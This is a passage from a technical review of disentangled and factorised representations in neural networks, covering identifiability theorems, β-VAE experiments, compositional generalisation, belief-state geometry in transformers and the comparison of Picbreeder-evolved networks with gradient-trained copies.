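Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) stated this problem as a theorem about disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors **z** with a joint probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations *f* give *f*(**z**) exactly the same distribution as **z**, even though every coordinate of *f*(**z**) depends on every factor.

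The proof converts the factors into Gaussian variables, rotates them and converts them back. Suppose hue and size are each uniform between 0 and 1, and an object has hue 0.9 and size 0.5. A standard Gaussian variable is 1.28 at its 90th percentile and 0 at its 50th, so the object becomes (1.28, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.91, −0.91), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.82, 0.18). If the hue now falls to 0.5 while the size stays the same, both new coordinates move to 0.5. Yet across all objects, the new coordinates fill the same square as evenly as the old ones.

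A generator that takes the new coordinates and undoes the transformation before drawing makes the same images as the original generator. A representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other, and an algorithm given only the images cannot determine which generator produced them.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, but real data may have further structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models might naturally settle on the right solution. Such a tendency is called an *inductive bias*. The practical question is whether anyone has found a reliable one.

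### The β-VAE

The best-known candidate is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It modifies the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress and rebuild its input. For each image **x**, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each of a few latent variables, often ten. The latents **z** take random values from those Gaussians, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training maximises

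$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z))$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*, and a fixed distribution *p*, normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. The penalty for one latent is ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). It is zero if the encoder always outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but then the latent carries no information. To distinguish images, the encoder has to move the means apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the penalty above zero. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from storing information in the latents. An ordinary VAE has *β* = 1, and a larger *β* gives the penalty more weight, which usually makes the reconstructions worse.

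The KL penalty alone can't pick out the true axes, because its prior, a set of independent standard Gaussians, is unchanged by rotation. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggested that the axes are set by the noise the encoder adds, which is independent for each latent. If position matters more than size for reconstructing an image, the code with the lowest penalty for a given reconstruction quality has one precise latent for position and one noisy latent for size. If each latent mixed position and size, the encoder could not set their precision separately.

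To test part of this idea, they gave a simplified model the true factors of simple white shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. At first it passed on only position. It added scale at about 6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and later shape and rotation. So the factors differ in how much they help. But horizontal and vertical position received equal shares of the information, so the explanation gives no reason to prefer those axes to two diagonals.

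### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether such biases work in practice. They compared six methods, each of which adds a penalty to the VAE, at six penalty strengths. They trained each version on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per dataset, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. All the models had the same architecture, with ten latents. Each dataset was generated from known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, so the researchers could score the results with six published metrics.

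| Metric | What earns a high score |
| --- | --- |
| BetaVAE | A linear classifier can tell which factor two batches of images share from how much each coordinate differs between them |
| FactorVAE | The coordinate that varies least shows which factor a batch of images shares |
| Mutual Information Gap | One coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other does |
| SAP | One coordinate predicts a factor much better than any other does |
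| DCI Disentanglement | Each coordinate helps to predict only one factor |
| Modularity | Each coordinate carries information about at most one factor |

The first five metrics broadly agreed, though how closely depended on the dataset. Modularity often disagreed with them. Several of these metrics penalise rotation heavily. If two similar factors lie along the diagonals between two coordinates, both coordinates are equally informative about each factor and the Mutual Information Gap is zero, although a linear readout could recover both factors perfectly. A factorised code can therefore score low because its directions don't line up with the units.

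The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The seed affected scores enough that a run with a bad penalty strength often outscored a run with a good one.

This matters more because Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error and the other label-free scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried reusing the method and penalty strength that had scored best in other runs. With the same dataset and metric but a new seed, this choice did at least as well as a randomly selected model 81 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 59 per cent with a different dataset, and to 55 per cent, barely better than chance, when the metric also differed.

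As the penalty rose, the randomly sampled latents generally became less correlated, which is what the methods were directly designed to do. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated.

### Extra information that fixes the axes

The factors become identifiable again when the data have some property that a rotation would change. One possibility is an *auxiliary variable*, an extra observation such as the time, a class label or a photograph's location. Suppose hue and size are independent Gaussians and the photographs come from two shops. Both factors have variance 1 in the first shop, but in the second the variance of hue is 4 while that of size stays at 1, so the round cloud of points becomes an ellipse. Coordinates rotated by 45 degrees are independent in the first shop but have a correlation of −0.6 in the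 second. Only the original axes are independent in both.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind for nonlinear mixtures in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. If the factors are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions change with it in suitable ways, one can often recover every factor up to order and a separate rescaling, which may be nonlinear. A shift in the averages alone is not enough. If the two shops differed only in average hue and size, both clouds would still be round and any rotation would fit equally well. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, a model with unlimited flexibility and training that finds the best possible solution, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out.

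Pairs of observations can also distinguish the original coordinates from rotated ones. In two neighbouring frames of a video, most factors stay the same. If only the hue of an object changes, only one of the original coordinates changes, but both of the rotated ones do. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that the factors can be recovered from such pairs if we know how many factors differ between the two images, even if we don't know which ones. The theorem also requires the set of unchanged factors to vary enough from pair to pair to single out each factor. If hue and size always changed together, for example, the pairs could not be used to separate them.

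Their practical method doesn't need the number. For each pair, it estimates which latents stayed the same and forces the two images to share those values. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, the method reliably produced disentangled representations, and the researchers could choose good models without labels. The contrast with the earlier experiment suggests that the earlier methods lacked information about what changes together, more than they lacked a better penalty.

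Factors are easier to recover if an experimenter can intervene on them. In many datasets, one factor limits the values of another, such as when large objects come only in dark colours. Setting the colour by hand breaks that link and changes which combinations are possible. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, used this change to prove that interventions that fix a factor's value can identify the factors up to order and scale, whatever their distributions and even if they are not independent. With less precise interventions, each recovered factor may remain mixed with a few others. *Sparsity* can also help. If hue and size are usually at their default values and rarely depart from them together, the data form a cross whose arms lie along the true axes. This is enough to recover the factors from a linear mixture, but not from a nonlinear one, because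 the 2018 theorem also applies to sharply peaked distributions.

Recent work has mostly relaxed these conditions or made them easier to check. *TRACE* (2026) proves that hidden variables can be recovered, up to order and rescaling, from time series collected in several settings with different dynamics. It also replaces an abstract requirement of "sufficient variability" with a concrete criterion. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives identifiability results for discrete factors when each observation depends on only a few of them. Less can be recovered when the changes between settings are less restricted. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that in this case one can still learn which variables cause which, but each recovered variable may be mixed with some of its causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*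 (2026), a broader overview, likewise explains that changes between settings identify a representation only if the model restricts what can change.

Full identifiability does not guarantee a model that is valid for predicting the effects of interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a counterexample in which one can recover two variables up to order and scale.

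### Unseen combinations

A factorised code is supposed to make new combinations of factors easy to represent. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by removing some combinations from the training images and checking whether VAEs could reconstruct them. In the easiest test they removed one of 243 combinations of shape, size, rotation and position, and all the models succeeded, however disentangled they were. In a harder test they removed every square from the right half of the image. The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but none of the models could reconstruct a square on the right. Those with entangled codes tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

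Another experiment trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, because no model had learned a perfectly disentangled code. This decoder also failed the harder test. A third experiment used a task that required combining properties from two images, such as the shape of one and the position of the other. Models trained on this task were more disentangled but showed the same pattern. Their reconstruction error on new images was lower than in training when one combination was missing (14 against 37), but about seven times higher than in training when a whole range was missing (346 against 50). The disentanglement score was also lower in the second case (0.71 against 0.96), so the larger error may partly reflect weaker disentanglement.

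*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) found that encoders were partly responsible for failures on unfamiliar combinations of factors. Even in models that were almost perfectly disentangled on familiar combinations, they often misplaced unfamiliar ones in the latent space. On the simple shapes, the codes for squares on the right, a combination left out of training, overlapped with codes for training images. So those models had learned a factorised code only for the combinations they had seen, and a disentanglement score computed on those combinations could not have revealed this.

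That explanation doesn't cover the decoder that received the true factors. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind to draw a blob at given horizontal and vertical coordinates, leaving out all blobs near the centre. When given coordinates there, the networks drew several blobs, superimposing memorised training images that matched one coordinate or the other. The networks received the coordinates separately, but later layers mixed them. When the researchers forced the network to turn each coordinate into its own pattern in image space, it generalised well from little data.

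These results come from small models and artificial images, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) notes in its account of earlier work that the link between disentanglement and generalisation is still unclear. The results still count against using either as a test for the other. A network with a perfectly factorised code can fail on new combinations because a later layer misuses that code.

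### Searching a trained network

The same theorem applies when the data are a trained network's activations instead of images. If the network has a factorised code, other coordinates can describe its activations just as well. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder trained only to rebuild its input. Any invertible remixing of its latents leaves the error unchanged if the decoder undoes the remixing. A latent that stands for speech in one solution may therefore be a blend of speech and music in another. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice but doesn't ensure a unique solution.

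If the linear representation hypothesis held, activations would be linear mixtures of features. Classical ICA could then identify the features up to order and scale, provided they were independent, non-Gaussian and no more numerous than the dimensions. Superposition would violate the last condition, and words such as "Christmas" and "December" already violate the first because they tend to occur together.

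A network can therefore have a factorised code that is impossible to discover from its activations alone. Finding independent coordinates is weak evidence of such a code, because Darmois's construction produces them from almost any data.

However, researchers can choose the inputs as well as observe activations. They can build pairs of sentences that differ in only a few respects, and this kind of evidence restores identifiability. Joshi and colleagues describe *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from such pairs and have an identifiability guarantee for the concepts that vary separately in them. How much researchers need to recover depends on their purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that detecting a property requires only that the recovered coordinates preserve linear separations, and that steering a model may require only the right subspace. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires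 recovering the individual component.

Failing to find independent factors is weak evidence that a network has no factorised code. The factors may never have varied separately in the data, the method may have settled on the wrong coordinates, or the random seed may have led to a poor solution. Failure is stronger evidence when the inputs varied the factors separately, many seeds give the same result, and the same method usually succeeds on networks with known features.

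## What small networks learn when the true parts are known

Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by training small networks on tasks they design, since they then know which factors a factorised code should contain. Two studies of small networks reached opposing conclusions. Shai and colleagues found that transformers represent independent hidden processes in separate subspaces, and they present this as a reason for "representational optimism". The phrase comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, in which Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that a network that performs well must have good internal representations. Their networks drew a picture almost perfectly, but the hidden units formed a disorganised patchwork.

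### Beliefs about two coins

Shai and colleagues start from what a network must track to predict the next token when a hidden process generates the tokens. The network never receives the state of that process, so it can at most have a probability for each possible state, given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a *predictive vector*. Two contexts with the same predictive vector call for the same predictions about every future token.

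For each token *x*, let the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing *x*. If *η*₀ is the list of probabilities before any token arrives, the predictive vector after *ℓ* tokens is

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_0\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)}}{\eta_0\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)} \mathbf{1}}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time. Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a vector of *d* probabilities therefore varies in only *d* − 1 dimensions.

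Suppose the hidden state consists of two coins lying under covers. The first is heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. A joint code stores a probability for each of the four outcomes (HH, HT, TH, TT). If the coins are independent, this list is the *tensor product* of the two separate lists, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other:

$$(p,\, 1-p) \otimes (q,\, 1-q) = (pq,\; p(1-q),\; (1-p)q,\; (1-p)(1-q))$$

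A factorised code stores the two lists side by side, as a *direct sum*:

$$(p,\, 1-p) \oplus (q,\, 1-q) = (p,\; 1-p,\; q,\; 1-q)$$

The joint code varies in three dimensions and the factorised code in two. For *N* factors whose separate lists have lengths *d*₁ to *d_N*, the numbers of dimensions are

$$\text{joint: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factorised: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

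Ten coins need 1,023 dimensions in a joint code and ten in a factorised one.

While the coins are independent, the factorised code loses nothing, because *p* and *q* determine all four joint probabilities. If someone looks under both covers and announces that the coins match, the joint probabilities become (½, 0, 0, ½), with both heads and both tails equally likely. Each coin is still heads with probability ½, as it is for two fair coins that nobody has looked at, whose joint probabilities are (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The factorised code has the same state in both cases, so it loses one bit of information, which is that seeing either coin would now reveal the other.

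So a factorised code stays exact only if each observation can be split into separate information about each factor. An observation that two coins landed "heads, then tails" can be split this way, but an observation that "they match" can't. The processes described earlier that influenced one another still met this condition.

As with redness in the 16-unit code, a successful linear probe doesn't show which code the network uses, because adding the HH and HT entries of the joint code also gives the probability that the first coin is heads. Shai and colleagues instead measured the number of dimensions filled, which differs between the two codes.

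### Five hidden processes

The training data came from five independent processes. Three had three hidden states each, so their predictive vectors were points in a triangle. The other two can't be described by any finite set of hidden states, but their predictive vectors were points in a disc. Coding each process separately took two dimensions per process, or ten in total, while a joint code took 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

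At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations had its own token, and a start-of-sequence marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The tokens were arbitrary integers, and the network was not told that a token stood for a combination of five symbols or that there were five processes.

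The main experiments used a four-layer transformer with 120 units in the measured layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most and ranks them by their share of the variance. Covering 95 per cent of the variance in the activations took about 100 of these directions before training and 11 after. The factorised code would need 10, and the joint code would need 135.

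A layer with 120 units is too small to hold the 242-dimensional joint code, so this result alone is weak evidence about which code the network would use if both would fit. Shai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with up to 480 units and again found the factorised code.

They next tested whether each process had its own subspace. They varied the symbols from one process while keeping the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped slightly. This count doesn't show that the subspaces are at right angles, because two lines 10 degrees apart also span two dimensions. A second test measured the angles directly, with a score that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one lies inside the other. During training the score fell sharply for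 all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two directions of each, which captured most of the predicted triangle or disc. The other directions carried little variance and still overlapped more.

The network also factorised its *token embeddings*, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. The tokens were arbitrary integers that did not reveal their parts, so the network had to learn this structure in training. After training, the 432 embeddings varied in about 12 dimensions. That is the number needed if each embedding is a sum of one component per process, with two dimensions for each process that has three symbols and three for each that has four.

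The task itself gives a reason to expect this. A transformer's last layer uses a linear readout to give each possible next token a score, and the scores act as logarithms of probabilities. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five terms, one for each process, so its logarithm is a sum. A state with five separate components suits a linear readout of that sum. The result therefore shows that transformers learn a factorised code when it is exact and suits the readout, but not that they are biased towards one in general.

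### When factorising costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues tried to test for a preference by making the factorised code inexact. To do this, they replaced each token with a random one with probability *ε*.

An example with two fair coins shows why noise has this effect. The coins are hidden, and a machine reports how both landed. Half the time it reports the true result, and half the time it reports one of the four possible outcomes at random. If it reports two heads, the probability of two heads rises to 0.625, and each of the other outcomes has a probability of 0.125. Each coin is now heads with probability 0.75. Someone who kept only that probability for each coin would put the chance of two heads at 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The coins are no longer independent because the report may have been random. If the first coin turns out to be tails, the report must have been random, and the chance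 that the second is heads drops back to 0.5.

With this kind of noise, the network could predict better by using more dimensions. Yet at every noise level from 0 to 50 per cent, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly spread into further dimensions, and the predictions improved as they did. Up to *ε* = 0.05, the final representation barely differed from the one learned without noise, and even at 0.5 the variance was spread more like the factorised prediction than the joint one.

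Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factorised codes and abandon them only under sustained pressure. The coin example suggests a simpler explanation. The announcement provides about 0.45 bits of information about the two coins, and the separate probabilities retain 0.38 bits of it, so a network that makes the largest improvements first would pass through a factorised stage even without such a bias. A better test would use data in which the relation between two factors matters more than either factor alone, as when a token depends only on whether two coins match. If a network still began by representing the coins separately, a bias towards factorising would be the natural explanation.

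Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a state forward, also factorised, but some did so less compactly than the transformers, depending on their architecture and width. A simple recurrent network with 32 units matched the transformers, with about ten dimensions covering 95 per cent of the variance, but one with 64 units used about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with extra machinery for memory, used more dimensions than the transformers even with 32 units. All of these networks used far fewer than the roughly 136 dimensions that the joint code would need by this measure. A simple recurrent network with 256 units had room for the joint code but didn't use it either. Linear readouts recovered all five processes from every network.

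### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every position also produces a picture, which shows how that unit responds to every possible input. Researchers can do this for every unit in the network, which is impossible for a language model.

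The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose the ones they liked, and received a new set drawn by mutated or crossbred copies of the networks that drew the chosen ones. The networks began small and gained units and connections over the generations. Visitors could publish their pictures, and others could continue breeding from them, usually without a fixed goal. One line of descent produced a skull, another a butterfly and a third an apple.

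To compare these networks with conventionally trained ones, Kumar and colleagues first rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers, without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the evolved picture at 256 by 256 pixels. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

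The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Some units represent the overall outline and others the eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained skull network, the hidden units show irregular patches and fine ripples that look little like a skull, and the left and right halves match only in the final output. The evolved apple network builds the stem and body separately and then combines them, while the trained one mixes both with the background.

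Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internals *fractured* and *entangled*. A representation is fractured if information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces, each used in a different context. It is entangled if things that should be independent influence each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps separate abilities apart.

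"Fractured" and "entangled" don't quite match the distinction between factorised and joint codes. In the 16-unit code for coloured shapes, redness is fractured because four unrelated units carry it. It isn't entangled, because each unit can change without disturbing the others. In the random 4-unit code, redness is both fractured and entangled. Kumar and colleagues are also concerned with the computation stored in a network's weights, whereas Shai and colleagues measured the activations.

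### Turning one weight at a time

In their main test, the *weight sweep*, the researchers varied one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. When a weight in the trained apple network changed the apple's size, it also changed the stem.

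The sweeps test causal independence, which the geometric measurements by Shai and colleagues don't. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions. The sweeps reveal such a difference between networks with almost the same output.

The evidence is partly visual, and the published figures show only some of the sweeps. Kumar and colleagues say they chose typical sweeps that showed both kinds of network at their best, and they released the complete set. They also repeated the training with ReLU units, since Picbreeder networks mix unusual activation functions such as sines and Gaussians, and found that the ReLU networks had irregular internals too.

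A factorised code could look just as disorderly unit by unit if it were rotated. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull network's layers along their principal components. The patterns became slightly more orderly but remained far from those of the evolved network. They then changed the weights in random directions, so that the result wouldn't depend on their choice of axes. The evolved network still produced recognisable, symmetrical skulls, while the trained one produced distortions.

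This answers the objection for symmetry. Any weighted sum of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical, so a change of axes could not have produced the asymmetrical patterns in the trained network's layers from purely symmetrical ones. The random sweeps are weaker evidence about whether parts such as the eyes and the mouth are represented separately. A random direction would move several features at once even in a perfectly factorised code, so the coherent results from the evolved network can't show that its features are separate.

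*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that different sets of weights can compute the same function with very different hidden activations, and that spare units allow more such sets. According to its theory, some features appear in every equivalent network, though they may be rescaled or duplicated, and others are optional. The evolved skull network needs few distinct patterns, so a trained copy with the same architecture has plenty of room for optional features. These may account for some of the disorder in the copy. In the ReLU networks, Kumar and colleagues observed skull shapes overlaid with fine ripples that cancelled out before the output.

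### Large signals and important ones

A pattern can dominate a visualisation of a layer's activity and contribute little to the output, and the reverse can also happen. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of ones and zeros. One answer was a simple linear function of the input, and the other was a complicated nonlinear one. The network learned both perfectly and answered correctly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, from which a linear readout produced both answers, the simple feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the complicated one for about 5 per cent.

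Single units showed the same imbalance. More units carried information about the easy feature than about the hard one, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more strongly to the easy one. A plot of the leading principal components showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and hardly any trace of the hard one. The bias also distorted comparisons between networks. A network that computed both features looked much like one that computed only the easy feature, and even networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar to each other.

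Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. The other is that nonlinear features can take several forms that no linear map converts into one another. For example, a network can compute an exclusive or with different sets of boundaries, and if it uses several of them, it spreads the feature over many weak directions.

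Both bodies of evidence are vulnerable to this problem. Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions that cover 95 per cent of the variance, which leaves out about as much as the hard feature occupied. The correlations that distinguish a joint code from a factorised one are nonlinear in the same way as an exclusive or, so they might well be represented in the variance left out. This hardly matters for the noiseless experiments, where a joint code would bring no benefit. It matters more for the noisy ones, where a network could have begun to represent the correlations between processes well before its dimension count rose. Shai and colleagues' conclusions about overlap between subspaces held for thresholds from 90 to 99 per cent, which makes a large undetected component unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one.

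For Kumar and colleagues, the risk is the opposite. Someone looking at pictures of hidden units notices the conspicuous patterns, which may not be the ones that matter for the output. Redrawing the layer along its principal components doesn't help, because these are ranked by variance rather than by their effect on the output. Weight sweeps are better because they measure that effect.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions also have limits. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found, often with the same variance-based tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another. Sweeping every weight avoids the first problem, but is only feasible in small networks.

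Their most extreme example is *homomorphic encryption*, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of the result the ordinary computation would give. Such a system could combine separate parts perfectly systematically while its internal states looked like noise to anyone without the key. Networks probably don't do this, since such computation is too slow for many practical purposes. But the example shows that disordered activations alone don't prove that a computation has no parts.

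### Coaxing gradient descent towards order

Several studies in 2026 revisited the Picbreeder comparison. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether wiring explained the difference between the evolved networks and their layered copies. The evolved networks have few connections, while the layered copies connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. They kept the sparse wiring, randomised the weights on those connections and trained the network by gradient descent. Some hidden units became symmetrical, but the result depended heavily on the training settings. In the original study, training a network with the evolved wiring, before it was converted into layers, had failed to reproduce the skull.

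They also tried to find an orderly network inside a trained one. Their method repeatedly removes units whose patterns closely resemble those of others in the same layer, then retrains the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving patterns were more regular and symmetrical. Other ways of pruning to the same size didn't have this effect. The score described below peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and dropped quickly with fewer or more.

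Do and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They changed each non-zero weight slightly, redrew the picture and used a vision-language model to check whether it still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that passed this check.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved in Picbreeder | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Trained, pruned by similarity (best version) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
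| Trained, pruned by three standard methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gap supports the original finding, but the score measures robustness more directly than factorisation. A weight passes if it barely affects the picture, or if it changes the eyes and mouth together and the result is still a skull.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, recreated the butterfly result and then added a second network, an autoencoder trained to compress the activation pattern of each hidden unit into two numbers and rebuild it. The main network was trained both to draw the butterfly and to keep these patterns easy to rebuild. With this added objective, gradient descent produced hidden units that were more symmetrical and more clearly related to the butterfly. It didn't succeed from every random starting point, and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. Joel Lehman and Kenneth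 Stanley also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

The result is evidence that gradient descent can reach orderly solutions, but it doesn't show that these solutions are factorised. The penalty rewards regular patterns, so one would expect them to appear. The version that compresses each unit's pattern also produced many redundant units, and redundancy is one of the symptoms that Kumar and colleagues associate with fracture.

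Sheppard and colleagues also looked for a practical benefit. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. Adding the most effective version of their method cut this to 8,000. Compression alone may explain part of the gain, because adding an autoencoder with fixed random weights also cut the number of steps, to 33,000 in the best case.

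Nobody has yet shown that a fresh run of Picbreeder would produce orderly networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt the website with vision-language models in place of human visitors, but it aimed to reproduce the original conditions, not the quality of the representations. The claim that this kind of search leads to factorised networks therefore rests on the original archive. Kumar and colleagues analysed three pictures from it in depth and cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that separately controllable parts are common in Picbreeder networks.

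### What the training data reward

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because their training data created very different incentives to factorise. In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, the five processes varied independently. There were about 10²¹ possible eight-token sequences, too many for any network to memorise, so tracking the five small processes was by far the easiest way to predict well.

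The network trained on all 65,536 pixels of the skull image, so it could learn the left and right halves separately and still score almost perfectly. Gradient descent failed to exploit the skull's symmetry, but the task did not reward doing so. Withholding most of the right half from training would have been a fairer test of whether the network could use the symmetry.

The width of the mouth, by contrast, never varied, so a network learning from one picture has no evidence that the mouth can open while the eyes stay the same. The evolved network also had information from people, who looked at variations of a picture in every generation and chose which ones to continue. Their choices reflected how faces and skulls ought to vary. The networks trained by gradient descent received only the final picture.

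Kumar and colleagues find this the interesting part of their result because it shows that a network can acquire separately adjustable parts without many examples of those parts varying. They attribute this mostly to the order in which features were discovered. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and the 36th iteration, long before anything resembled a skull, and everything later was built on it. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the same algorithm evolved networks towards a fixed Picbreeder image, without people choosing along the way, and the resulting networks were larger and more convoluted than the originals.

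Concluding that large models are fractured in the same way requires further evidence, and Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 answered both correctly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean that a single procedure had replaced the fragments, or only that there were now enough fragments to cover the common cases.

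To connect the two lines of work, they propose training one network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight, and so on, with an input that specifies which one to draw. If the mouths and eyes varied independently across the skulls, the training data would contain evidence of that independence, as the data from the five hidden processes did. Weight sweeps could then show whether the network had learned to control the mouth and the eyes separately, and roughly how many skulls that took.

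## What generalising to new combinations requires

Training data include only a small share of the possible combinations of features. A collection of photographs from the web has many cats on people and few people on cats, but a useful model should recognise a person in both. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a model can dependably handle new combinations through linear readouts only if its code is factorised in a strict sense, as a sum of components at right angles to one another.

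### Three corners of a parallelogram

Suppose a network represents four objects as these points in a plane:

| | Circle | Star |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Green | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |

Changing red to green adds (3, 0) whatever the shape, and changing a circle to a star adds (0, 2) whatever the colour. The points are therefore the corners of a parallelogram (here a rectangle), and any three of them determine the fourth:

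$$h_{\text{green star}} = h_{\text{green circle}} + h_{\text{red star}} - h_{\text{red circle}} = (4,1) + (1,3) - (1,1) = (4,3)$$

A linear readout only draws a boundary between its training examples; it doesn't calculate the missing corner. Suppose the training examples are the red circle, the red star and the green circle, and the colour boundary runs as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary is then the vertical line at 2.5, and the green star, at 4, falls on the green side. Leaving out any other object instead gives the same line.

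Sliding both stars to the right makes the parallelogram lean. The formula for the fourth corner still holds, but the readouts get worse:

| Stars moved right by | Colour boundary | Readouts' answers for the missing object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Same whichever object is missing | Always right |
| 0.5 | Depends on which object is missing | Always right |
| 2 | Depends on which object is missing | Wrong for two of the four |

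With a shift of 2 and the red star missing from training, the colour boundary is still at 2.5. The red star is now at 3, so the readout classifies it as green. Additive components are enough to calculate the missing state, but a readout trained in the usual way may also need those components to be at right angles.

### Divisibility, transferability and stability

Uselis and colleagues fix an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a state, and vary the examples used to train the readouts. A combination of values for the *k* factors is *c* = (*c*₁, …, *c_k*), and *h_c* is the state for that combination. A readout trained on a set *T* of combinations gives value *j* of factor *i* a score *r*, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and picks the value with the highest score.

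*Divisibility* means that the space has room for every combination. For each *c*, there must be some point **h** where the readouts give the right value for all the factors at once:

$$\arg\max_j \, r_{i,j}(h) = c_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

*Transferability* means that readouts trained on any permitted set *T* are right about every combination, including those outside *T*:

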